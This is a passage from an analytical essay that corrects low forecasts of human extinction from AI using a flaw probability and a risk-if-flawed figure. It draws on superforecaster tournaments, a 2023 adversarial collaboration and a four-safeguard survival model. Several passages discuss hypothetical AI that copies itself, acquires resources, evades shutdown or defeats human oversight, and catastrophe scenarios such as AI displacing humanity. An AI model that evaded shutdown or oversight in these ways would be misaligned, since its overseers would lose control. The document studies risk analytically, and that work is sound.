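About one in 43 of the events to which a good forecaster gives 2.3% should happen, and anyone who looks for the worst miss among dozens of questions will find one. Such a miss is a reason to trust a source less only if some other view gave the event a higher probability. We can then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much less to trust it.

Suppose a reader starts with a 10% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning about AI is flawed, the top of the range that the scientific records supported. The reader assigns half of that to an error about the speed of AI progress and half to some other error, such as overestimating how hard it would be to kill everyone. If the superforecasters are wrong about speed, the reader uses the experts' 8.6% as the probability of an Olympiad gold by July 2025. Otherwise, the reader keeps the superforecasters' 2.3%.

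- Sound reasoning: 90% × 2.3% = 2.07%
- Wrong about speed: 5% × 8.6% = 0.43%
- Wrong about something else: 5% × 2.3% = 0.115%

These add up to 2.615%, so after the gold medal the chance that they are wrong about speed is 0.43 / 2.615, or about 16%. The chance of a different error falls slightly, from 5% to 4.4%. The flaw chance therefore rises from 10% to 21%. The whole increase comes from speed, because AI's success at mathematics is no evidence about whether people on remote islands would survive an attack.

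The superforecasters also gave the three other results in the tournament lower probabilities than the experts did. If all four were independent, the flaw chance would rise to about 78%. They aren't, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them. A reader might reasonably count them as one surprise or as two of the same size, with these results:

| Flaw chance at the start | After one surprise | After two surprises |
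|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 7% |
| 5% | 11% | 28% |
| 10% | 21% | 45% |

For the 0.38% forecast from 2022, a flaw chance between 10% and 45% seems reasonable. The table's top row is hard to defend, because 1% was already the most generous starting value that the scientific records allowed. The upper end of the range depends on using the experts' 8.6% as the alternative to 2.3%. Someone who thought a person with a correct view of AI would have given the gold medal a 20% chance would raise the flaw chance from 10% to 35% after a single surprise.

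A forecaster who gives 0.38% today, knowing about the Olympiad and the Riemann hypothesis, may need a smaller correction, because she has had the chance to fix this mistake. Superforecasters do seem to have changed their views. Among people who answered LEAP's question about AI's effect on society in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates about twice as much as experts did. If AGI arrives this century, superforecasters now expect it in 2047 and experts in 2050. But the forecasts of superforecasters and the best AI systems were still too slow in the summer of 2026, so the mistake may be only partly fixed.

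### What an error about speed implies for extinction

Sceptics can reasonably reply that the superforecasters' mistake about how fast AI improves affects only one of their premises. The record hasn't tested the others, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the ability of humans to defend themselves, so the mistake is only weak evidence that their extinction forecast is wrong. In the formula, it raises e but leaves open how large q should be. Even when asked to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave extinction a probability of only 1%.

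A critic can answer that the premises are connected. If AI improves quickly, governments have less time to regulate it, and people have less time to notice a danger and refuse to hand over critical systems. The sceptics' reasons for thinking that humanity would be safe included both regulation and refusal. This is a fair point about those two reasons, but rapid progress does much less to weaken the claim that extinction is hard to bring about.

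The forecasters' record on extinction itself can't settle whether their reasoning was flawed, because surviving to 2030 will be very weak evidence between two forecasts that both put survival at nearly 100%. The superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction through AI by 2030, and the AI experts gave 0.02%. By Bayes' theorem, survival will raise the odds in favour of the superforecasters' forecast over the experts' by a factor of only about 1.0002. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the same comparison gives 1.003.

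### Whether accuracy carries over to long-range questions

Murphy and colleagues cite research that found superforecasters stayed accurate on geopolitical questions for several years. Nobody has shown that this accuracy extends to questions about 2100. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

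The institute first used the tournament's resolved questions to test whether more accurate participants gave different forecasts of various risks by 2100. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on those questions and found that the correlations between accuracy and the forecasts were all close to zero. The forecasts of the most accurate participants therefore give no grounds for defending the 0.38% or for attacking it as too low. But many of the scored questions were about climate and weapons, so the test mostly measured general accuracy and may have missed a link with accuracy about AI in particular.

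Another hint comes from LEAP. Some members of its public sample had already answered forecasting questions in other studies, so the researchers knew how accurate they were. The more accurate ones tended to expect slower progress on the Millennium problems, new drugs and self-driving taxis, but faster growth in AI investment. The correlations were weak, none stronger than 0.27. Still, people who had done better on other questions tended to be slightly more doubtful that AI would make the progress it then made on the Millennium problems.

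More evidence will come in 2030, when another group of tournament questions resolves. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts a 9% chance that Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Those answers will show how accurate the forecasts were over about eight years, which is only a tenth of the way to 2100.

The AI models that may now match superforecasters raise the same problem. The match is uncertain because the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has to extrapolate from human forecasts made in 2024. In Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus, but by a margin that could easily be chance. These contests are also about the near future. The questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* all resolved between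 January and May 2026, and a typical one asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

Alexander, who spoke to people at the institute, describes two weaknesses of AI forecasters that matter for predicting extinction. They do worse on conditional questions, and a forecast of extinction depends on many conditions. They have also underestimated AI progress, as the human superforecasters have. Alexander writes that some experts told of this pattern see no problem in it, and any good forecaster can have a few bad years. But if it is a real bias, the AI models behind the institute's risk dashboard may share it. Their 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 would then reflect the same underestimate of AI progress as the superforecasters' much lower numbers, and matching the superforecasters on questions about car deliveries would not prevent that.

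## Estimate the risk if the sceptical reasoning is wrong

A flaw chance gives a floor only when a reader multiplies it by the risk if flawed, q, which is the harder number to find. One difficulty is that "the reasoning is wrong" covers many mistakes, some far more dangerous than others, and q is the average of the risks they would leave, weighted by how likely each mistake is. Suppose that nine flaws in ten would leave the risk of extinction at 1%, and the tenth would leave it at 20%. Then:

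q = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

More than two thirds of this comes from the rarer mistake, so a reader needs to know what would follow if each of the sceptics' reasons failed alone, and how likely several are to fail together.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to the 2022 tournament. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction through AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy,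 which paid for the study, suggested the first candidates for this group.

Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is slightly broader than extinction as the tournament defined it.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's views. By the end, both groups could state the other's best arguments well, but their forecasts had hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because of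 the attention governments and the public were paying to AI after the release of GPT-4. The two groups' final forecasts did not overlap, ranging from one in a million to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% in the concerned group.

The organisers also wanted to know what would change people's minds. They and the participants suggested about 250 events that might do so, nearly all of them by 2030, and the organisers turned the best suggestions into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it happened.

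The question most likely to narrow the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. But the organisers expected the answer to shrink the gap between a typical pair's forecasts only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, mostly because the concerned participants would lower theirs if METR found no such abilities. The median sceptic thought there was a 1% chance that METR would find them.

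Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. If three of five named researchers on AI alignment (the work of giving AI goals that are safe for people) halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median estimate among the tournament's superforecasters reached 5% by 2030.

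### When a single reason fails

The sceptics gave four main reasons for their low forecasts. They thought that AI would take a long time to become dangerous, that killing everyone is very hard, that people would see warnings and respond, and that history gives little reason to expect extinction. Many also saw no good evidence that AI would want to harm people. Some of the questions test these reasons, so the answers show what the sceptics would believe if one of them were wrong.

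| Reason | Event that would count against it | Sceptics' forecast if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | The world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year before 2070 | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| Killing everyone is hard | In 2030, top superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.75% | 0.19% |
| People respond to warnings | By 2030, AIs kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 0.10% |
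| AI stays under control | METR finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 0.10% |

These are the sceptics' own estimates of something close to q, and they are four to thirteen times as high as the forecasts beside them. They are also sensitive to how long people spent on them. The organisers asked about the two deadly events twice, allowing ten minutes for one answer and about an hour for the other. With more time, the sceptics' answer rose from 0.32% to 1.3%, while the concerned group's fell from 37% to 17%.

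The sceptics expected AI to become very capable, but thought its wider effects would come slowly, because robots lag behind software, some important tasks would still need people, and businesses adopt new tools slowly. Their median chance of AI surpassing humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the concerned group said 2045. One sceptic said his view would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

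The Forecasting Research Institute measured the effect of speed more directly in LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. It asked for the risk of an AI catastrophe under different assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts were:

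| Catastrophe through AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so a critic can't use the 10% as the risk of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction through AI was 18% of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was 25%. If those shares also applied here, the 10% under rapid progress would correspond to roughly a 1.8% to 2.5% chance of extinction, and the 2% under slow progress to about 0.4% or 0.5%. The share could well be higher under rapid progress, since a more capable AI would have more ways to reach the survivors.

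The fivefold difference in risk between slow and rapid progress by 2100 matches the sceptics' answers about economic growth, which go from 0.10% to 0.5%. It is also close to the change among the tournament's superforecasters, who raised their median from 0.225% to 1% when the institute asked them to assume AGI by 2070. An error about speed alone therefore seems to multiply the risk by about five, which gives a q of roughly 2% for a stated forecast of 0.38%.

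The effect of an error about the speed of AI progress depends on the kind of progress. The sceptics' median forecast of extinction would be 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, compared with 0.10% if it didn't. So by their own account, success at mathematics, which forecasters have repeatedly underestimated, would barely change their forecasts of extinction.

**The difficulty of killing everyone.** The sceptics gave a median 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100, about eight times their forecast for existential catastrophe. If killing the survivors turned out to be easy but the sceptics were right about everything else, the risk of sudden extinction could rise to about 1% but no further, because an AI would have to kill most people to kill everyone. By the same reasoning, the estimate from the tournament's superforecasters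 could rise no higher than 2.13%, their forecast for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

This limit no longer applies if the mistake also affects the chance that AI starts killing people at all. A sceptic with the alias Blake argued that no society has tried to hunt down every last cockroach, and that an AI would have as little reason to hunt down every last person. Concerned participants answered that an AI might want the land, energy and materials that people depend on, and could wipe out humanity as a side effect of using them. If they are right, Blake is wrong both about whether an AI would have a reason to do things that kill everyone and about how much trouble it would take.

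The sceptics think AI would do visible harm long before it could threaten everyone, and that people would then restrain it. Two deadly events, the second worse than the first, would be evidence against this, and the sceptics' highest answer in the table, 1.3%, was for the case where both happen. LEAP's forecasters disagreed about whether warning events would lead to protective rules before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

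Governments have shown they can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. But the models were already on the market, and the order did not stop anyone from building stronger ones.

**The rarity of extinction.** No question in the study tests this reason, which concerns the probability a forecaster should start from. Humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, and most predictions of its end have been wrong. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study made the sceptical case by listing things that have never happened. Nobody has built AGI, no weapon able to kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain could run without people. The commenter argued that anyone who predicts a break with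 this record has to explain why the future will be different.

That is a reasonable starting point, but the sceptics themselves gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century, so they expect at least one item on the list to stop being true, or nearly so. The concerned group used a different precedent, in which the arrival of a more intelligent species (humans) often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. If the sceptics' precedent is the wrong one, they lose the starting point from which they judged every route to disaster unlikely. This failure could therefore raise q more than any of the others, and it is also the hardest to quantify.

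### Safeguards that fail together

Losing one reason leaves the others in place, which is why the single failures lead to risks of only about 1% or 2%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to think about losing several. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
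- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal.

Any one of these safeguards is enough to prevent a disaster, so a disaster requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate its probability by multiplying each safeguard's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. Someone who gives every safeguard a 90% chance of holding gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. At 50% each, the result is 6.25%, and at 10% each, about 66%.

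They think 90% for each is unreasonably optimistic and that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure of one of the two plateaus still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total below 5%, that person must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work. Their "destruction" includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and people's loss of control over their own lives, over a few thousand years. The sceptics in the 2023 study gave 30% to a similar range of bad outcomes over a thousand years, so they might accept the 5% and still say 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. The model also doesn't include the difficulty of killing everyone as a safeguard, which matters for extinction but not for loss of control.

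The model is most useful for showing how a hidden mistake can get past several safeguards. Take a forecaster who believes that each of the four has a 90% chance of holding and that they are independent, so that the failure of one doesn't affect the others. She gets 0.01%. Now allow a 5% chance that she has made one mistake that affects all four, and that in that case each has only a 50% chance of holding:

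0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 6.25% = 0.32%

The risk is 32 times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared mistake. Looking at the safeguards separately would not reveal this, because each one now has an 88% chance of holding, barely below the 90% she started with. If their failures were independent, multiplying the four 12% chances of failure would give a risk of only 0.02%.

The difference arises because each failure is evidence of the shared mistake. The chance that she made the mistake rises from 5% to 21% after one safeguard fails, 57% after two and 87% after three. By then the last safeguard has only a 55% chance of holding. Anyone who uses the method of Cappelen and colleagues should therefore be less confident in each successive safeguard, unless there is good reason to think it would withstand whatever made the others fail.

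Underestimating the speed of AI progress is a plausible shared mistake. If AI improves much faster than a forecaster predicts, the expected technical barriers do not exist, governments have less time to agree on a ban, and researchers have less time to develop alignment and oversight. Both optimistic and pessimistic LEAP forecasters agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

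*What are the odds?*, a commentary on the survival stories, describes other links between the safeguards. The best way to oversee a very powerful AI may be to use another AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. If half of all oversight methods depend on alignment, then after alignment fails, oversight has a 25% chance of working instead of the 50% a neutral observer would have given it. The total risk rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%, or to about 10.4% if we also count the methods that depend on a ban. One safeguard can also weaken another. If a ban on research held for a while and then failed, people might be left with outdated tools for controlling a powerful AI.

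Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts there would always be a warning. She compares some risks from AI to a financial crisis, in which banks become fragile over many years while everything appears to work, until a shock brings down the whole system. If AI spreads through the economy, politics and the military in the same way, a technical plateau would not make people safe, because the danger would come from the number of connected systems rather than the power of any one of them. There might also be no earlier accident serious enough to prompt a ban.

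The commentary that found the links also offers sceptics some support. The list of survival stories may be incomplete, and every addition lowers the risk. Adding one unknown safeguard at 50% cuts the 6.25% to about 3.1%. Adding four cuts it to 0.39%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure for extinction. The match is a coincidence, and the commentary argues that nobody can know how many unknown safeguards to include. The result depends so heavily on that number that the model can't be used to set q. It does show that a reader who allows for unknown ways to fail should also allow for unknown safeguards.

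### Three figures for the risk if flawed

A critic who wants one number for q can take it from the sceptics' opponents, from the sceptics themselves, or from a base rate.

| Source of q | Figure by 2100 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 3% (extinction) | Showing that the sceptics are wrong doesn't show that the experts are right |
| Concerned group in 2023 | 20% (existential catastrophe) | The organisers chose people who they expected would give high forecasts |
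| Sceptics' own answers if a reason fails | 0.5% to 1.3% (existential catastrophe) | Most of their other reasons stay in place |
| Humanity's survival so far | about 0.05% (extinction) | Assumes that a century with advanced AI is like the others |

If the sceptics are wrong, their opponents' figures are not necessarily right, because there are more than two possible views. The sceptics could be wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't seek to destroy anyone. Of the two figures, 3% is the better choice, since the tournament's organisers did not select experts for being worried.

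The sceptics' own figures are useful because sceptics have no motive to exaggerate the danger. But they are probably too low for q. A sceptic who imagines METR finding a dangerous ability still believes that killing everyone is hard and that governments will react, so her figure doesn't allow for a mistake that affects several of her beliefs at once.

The base rate in the table comes from applying Laplace's rule of succession to humanity's past, counted as 2,000 centuries without extinction. The rule estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in n trials as 1 in n + 2, which here is about 0.05%. Using this rate would lower the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it relies on the same precedent that the sceptics may be wrong about. The concerned group's precedent, the fate of large mammals after humans arrived, would give a much higher figure, though how high depends on which species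 and continents one counts. One concerned participant lowered his forecast during the study after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened. Neither precedent settles q, because choosing between them is a large part of the dispute.

Sceptics may reply that q is tiny whatever mistake they have made. Blake argued that AI could develop in countless ways, and that people who worry about extinction find it much easier to imagine the disastrous ones than the harmless ones. A second commenter on the institute's summary added that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, so a flaw in the sceptics' case does little to support the other side's. Both points are good reasons to reject 20%. They are weaker reasons to reject 1%, because the sceptics themselves gave about 1% when they imagined being wrong, some ten times their usual forecast. One of them said, "I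 think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

The sceptics' forecast also limits q. If their 0.12% already allows for error and the chance of a serious mistake is 10%, q can be at most 1.2%, which fits their own conditional answers well. A sceptic who accepted the concerned group's 20% as q would have to put her chance of a serious mistake at 0.6% or less, which is below even the lowest rate that the scientific records support.

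For extinction by 2100, a value of q between 1% and 3% has the best support. The lower end comes from the sceptics' own answers, the middle from LEAP's rapid scenario after the rough conversion to extinction, and the top from the AI experts. A value of 10% would require that one mistake often undermines several of the sceptics' reasons at once. If a single failed reason leaves a risk of 2% and a shared mistake leaves 20%, about 44% of all flaws would have to be shared mistakes. The links between the safeguards make some shared mistakes likely, but nobody has shown that they are that common.

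## Combine the estimates and see whether the forecast stays below one percent

In 2022, superforecasters put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 0.38% (p). The evidence supports a 10% to 45% chance that their reasoning is flawed (e), and a 1% to 3% risk of extinction if it is (q). The formula for the corrected forecast, p + e(q − p), gives 0.44% for the lowest pair of values and 1.56% for the highest. Values nearer the middle, 20% and 2%, give 0.70%, nearly twice the stated forecast. The corrected forecast is therefore probably still below one percent.

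The table covers a wider range, including the higher values of q that some critics prefer.

| Flaw chance | q = 1% | q = 3% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.39% | 0.41% | 0.48% | 0.58% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.86% | 1.36% |
| 10% | 0.44% | 0.64% | 1.34% | 2.34% |
| 20% | 0.50% | 0.90% | 2.30% | 4.30% |
| 45% | 0.66% | 1.56% | 4.71% | 9.21% |

The combined forecast is a weighted average of 0.38% and q, the chance of catastrophe if the reasoning is flawed, so it always lies between the two. If q is 1%, the forecast can't exceed 1%, however likely a flaw is. If two readers both put the chance of a flaw at 10%, but one sets q at 1% and the other at 20%, their forecasts are 0.44% and 2.34%.

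### The flaw chance needed to reach one percent

Setting the corrected forecast equal to 1% and solving for e gives the flaw chance at which the forecast crosses that line:

e = (1% − p) / (q − p)

| Risk if flawed | Flaw chance needed, starting from 0.38% | Flaw chance needed, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38% | 50% |
| 3% | 24% | 33% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 5% |

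With q at 3%, the top of the supported range, the flaw chance must be at least 24% for the forecast to reach 1%. That is possible given the superforecasters' record, but only if their misses on AI count as more than one surprise. With q at 10%, even the lowest supported flaw chance is enough. If the flaw chance is 10%, q must be at least 6.6%, and if it is 45%, q must be at least 1.8%.

The right-hand column starts from a much lower forecast. One sceptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended at one in a million for existential catastrophe by 2100, a slightly broader event than extinction. With a 10% chance of a flaw and a q of 3%, the corrected forecast is 0.30%, nearly all of it from the floor. The same values raise 0.38% to 0.64%, so the correction shrinks the gap between the two forecasts from a factor of 3,800 to a factor of about two. A reader who accepts those values of e and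 q can ignore most of the argument about whether the right forecast is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Readers who are unsure of e and q can put their average values into the formula only if the two don't rise and fall together. Suppose a reader thinks the low pair (10% and 1%) and the high pair (45% and 3%) are equally likely. The averages, 27.5% and 2%, give 0.83%. The correct answer is 1.00%, the average of the 0.44% and 1.56% that the two pairs give separately. It is higher because a flaw is more likely under the high pair, so the average q given that a flaw exists is about 2.6%, not 2%. For AI, e and q probably do rise together, since faster progress than the sceptics expected would raise both.

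The 1% threshold is only a round number. Ord and colleagues instead derive a threshold from what is at stake. In their example, the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth and kill the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, e times q has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If e, the chance of a flaw, is one in ten thousand, q can be no higher than 0.15%. By the same standard, today's population could accept an extinction risk of about one in eight million. Even uncorrected, the superforecasters' 0.38% amounts to about 31 million expected deaths, so someone who judges risks this way has reason to act whether or not the corrected figure reaches 1%.

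### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

Some forecasters would instead average the log-odds of p and q. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the numbers instead of adding them.

The two methods can give very different answers. With a flaw chance of 5% and a q of 20%, the formula raises a forecast of 0.38% to 1.36%. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights raises it only to about 0.47%, because the weighted geometric mean of 262 to 1 against and 4 to 1 against is 213 to 1 against. If p is one in a million, the formula still gives 1%, since its result can't fall below the flaw chance times q. Averaging log-odds has no such floor and gives about two in a million.

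There are good arguments for averaging log-odds when the numbers are several people's opinions about the same question. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions at Metaculus, averaging the log-odds of users' forecasts gave a Brier score of 0.116, against 0.122 for averaging their probabilities (lower is better). A commenter on the essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests a possible reason, based on a simulation of experts who each looked at the same developing evidence at a different, random time. Those who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts, which have more influence when log-odds are averaged. Another commenter imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers, where nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives one in 100, which is absurd, while averaging the log-odds gives about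 one in 20 million.

The essay argues for averaging probabilities, partly because averaging log-odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. Averaging log-odds gives each event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while averaging probabilities gives each a third. Some commenters would rescale the three answers to add up to 100%, but then the probability of A would depend on whether anyone had also asked the experts about B and C.

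The essay also explains that averaging probabilities is exactly right when one of several models is correct and nobody knows which. The formula fits this case because the forecaster's reasoning is either sound or flawed. A reader who accepts a 5% chance of a flaw, and a 20% risk of catastrophe if there is one, must accept a total risk of at least 1%, so she can't also accept 0.47%. Many supporters of averaging log-odds make the same exception for models that can't both be true.

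Neither average works well when experts have separate evidence. If two people both start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their forecast to 25%, someone who starts at 50% and learns of both pieces of evidence should lower theirs to 10%. Sceptics could argue that, in the same way, several superforecasters who independently reach low forecasts justify an even lower one. But the superforecasters in the tournament had spent months in teams discussing the same arguments, so their forecasts were not fully independent.

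### A survey that gives 1.6%, 9.6% or 17%

A 2022 survey shows how much this choice matters. Forty-two people, recruited through blogs and forums where AI risk is a regular topic, gave probabilities for six steps that would lead to humanity losing control of AI and suffering a catastrophe. Multiplying each person's six answers gives forecasts with a mean of about 17%. The organiser instead ran 5,000 simulations, each using a randomly chosen person's answer for each step. The simulated forecasts had a mean of 9.6% and a geometric mean of odds equivalent to 1.6%, which he presented as the best estimate.

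His reason was that high and low answers don't cancel out when the steps are multiplied together. If four steps have a 60% chance each and the fifth has 10%, the combined probability is 1.3%, and a sixth step can't raise it even if it is certain. So about half of the simulations put the risk below 3%, and he concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

That conclusion can be true even if the probability of catastrophe isn't 1.6%. Suppose a gambler wins if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other is drawn at random from a box of two, one of which lands heads 98% of the time and the other 2%. The gambler's chance of winning is 49% or 1%, depending on the coin drawn, so someone who plays many times, drawing a new coin each time, will win about 25% of the games. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. A gambler who believed the 9% would turn down a bet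 that pays $80 for a win and loses $20 otherwise, although the bet earns $5 a game on average. The survey's simulations vary in a similar way. In about one in twenty, the risk is 50% or more, and those few account for much of the 9.6%.

The random mixing also makes sense only if each person's errors on different steps are unrelated. If an optimist gives every step 10% and a pessimist gives every step 99%, their forecasts are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two gives an average of 2.6%, because most simulated forecasters agree with the optimist about at least one step. The organiser found some correlation between people's answers but thought it too weak to change his conclusion. Someone who is wrong about how fast AI will improve is likely to be wrong about several steps, so the 17% is probably the fairer summary of what these people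 believed. They were also a self-selected group with a strong interest in AI risk, so none of the three figures is a good value for q.

### What the median leaves out

The 0.38% is a median, and the tournament's individual answers show how far a median can fall below the mean. Forecasts of extinction through AI by 2100 are available for 163 participants (superforecasters and experts together), seven of whom answered exactly zero. For the other 156, the median answer is equivalent to a yearly risk of 0.013%. The mean is 0.12%, about nine times higher, and the geometric mean is 0.0055%, less than half the median. Including the seven zeros would have made the geometric mean zero.

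The mean suits a reader who gives every answer equal weight, while the median suits one who suspects that a few extreme answers are careless or confused. The median did well in the Forecasting Research Institute's scoring, but it was compared with individual forecasters on resolved questions, so the result doesn't show that the median beats the mean for rare disasters.

The choice between the mean and the median also affects the correction. The answers that raise the mean come mostly from people who think the low forecasters are wrong. A reader who starts from the mean and then adds a correction with q taken from those same people counts their opinion twice. The formula works better with the median, or with one forecaster's number and her reasons for it.

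### Forecasts near certainty, and doubts about the method

Very high forecasts need the same correction. Suppose a pessimist is 99% sure that AI will cause extinction, but there is a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed and a 10% risk of extinction if it is. His corrected forecast is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 10%, or 90.1%. However strong his argument, the corrected forecast can't exceed 91% unless he lowers the chance of a flaw or raises the risk of extinction if there is one. The same two values raise the superforecasters' forecast from 0.38% to 1.34%, or about one percentage point, and lower the pessimist's by almost nine.

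Mid-range forecasts change proportionally less. The concerned group in the 2023 study ended with a median of 20%. If we assume a 10% chance that they are wrong, and use the superforecasters' 0.38% as the risk in that case, their forecast drops to 18%.

A reader may also doubt the formula. Ord and colleagues calculated that even with a 90% chance that their method is wrong, it would still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million, but the same doubt would leave the AI forecast close to where it started. If there is a 90% chance that 0.38% should stand unchanged and a 10% chance that 1.34% is right, the average is 0.48%. Ord and colleagues think the method could fail only if there were a flaw in decision theory, which they say "would be very big news". Wrong values for e and q are a much more likely cause of a wrong answer.

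### Mistakes that spoil the calculation

The most common mistake is correcting a forecast that already allows for error. A forecast allows for error if the forecaster would give a lower number were she certain that her reasoning was sound.

Another mistake is to take p from a question about extinction and q from a question about catastrophe. The AI experts in the tournament gave 12% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 3% for extinction. With a flaw chance of 10%, using 12% as q gives 1.54% for extinction, above the one percent line, while using 3% gives 0.64%. For catastrophe, p should be the superforecasters' 2.13% and q the experts' 12%, which gives 3.1%.

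Mixing forecasts for different dates can cause larger errors. The superforecasters gave a one-in-a-million chance of extinction through AI by 2030. Combining this with the experts' 3% for 2100 and a 10% chance of a flaw gives 0.3%. Using the experts' 2030 figure of 0.02% instead gives about one in 48,000, which is about 140 times lower. The mistake is easy to notice when the results for different dates are compared, because a corrected risk of 0.3% by 2030 and 0.64% by 2100 would mean that almost half of the century's risk falls by 2030.

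The hardest mistake to detect is choosing q to get the answer one wants. A critic who wants a corrected forecast of 1% and puts the flaw chance at 10% can work backwards to a q of 6.6%, then look for reasons to believe it. A sceptic can set q to 1%, which keeps the corrected forecast from exceeding 1% whatever the flaw chance. Two signs of this mistake are that the reasons for q appear only after the result, and that q changes when the reader revises e but the corrected forecast does not. Writing down both values, with the evidence for each, before doing the calculation makes this harder to do by accident.

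## Check when a very low forecast can stand

The main objection in principle to the formula is that it raises almost any forecast that is low enough. Nobody can be completely sure that anything is safe, so a method that turns small doubts into a minimum risk might rule out every very low forecast, including correct ones.

### The pencil

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument might seem to prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so the world seems just as likely to end because someone did not drop it. The expected losses from dropping it and not dropping it therefore balance, and either choice is acceptable.

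This is the logic of Bob's lottery ticket. Someone who is wrong about pencils still has no reason to think that dropping one is more dangerous than holding one. But the reply works only if people notice the ways an action could cause harm, and sometimes they don't. The designers of Castle Bravo saw no way for lithium-7 to add to the explosion, but they did know that exploding a hydrogen bomb is more dangerous than leaving it alone. A better test is whether anyone has a reason to expect more harm from acting than from not acting, even if they can't say exactly how the harm would happen.

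AI differs from the pencil on this test, because even the sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk at around 1% if some of their reasons failed. A forecast of extinction *through AI* counts only the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be lowered by arguing that AI might save humanity from some other disaster. A sceptic could use that argument to claim that building AI and not building it carry similar risks, which matters to someone deciding whether to build it.

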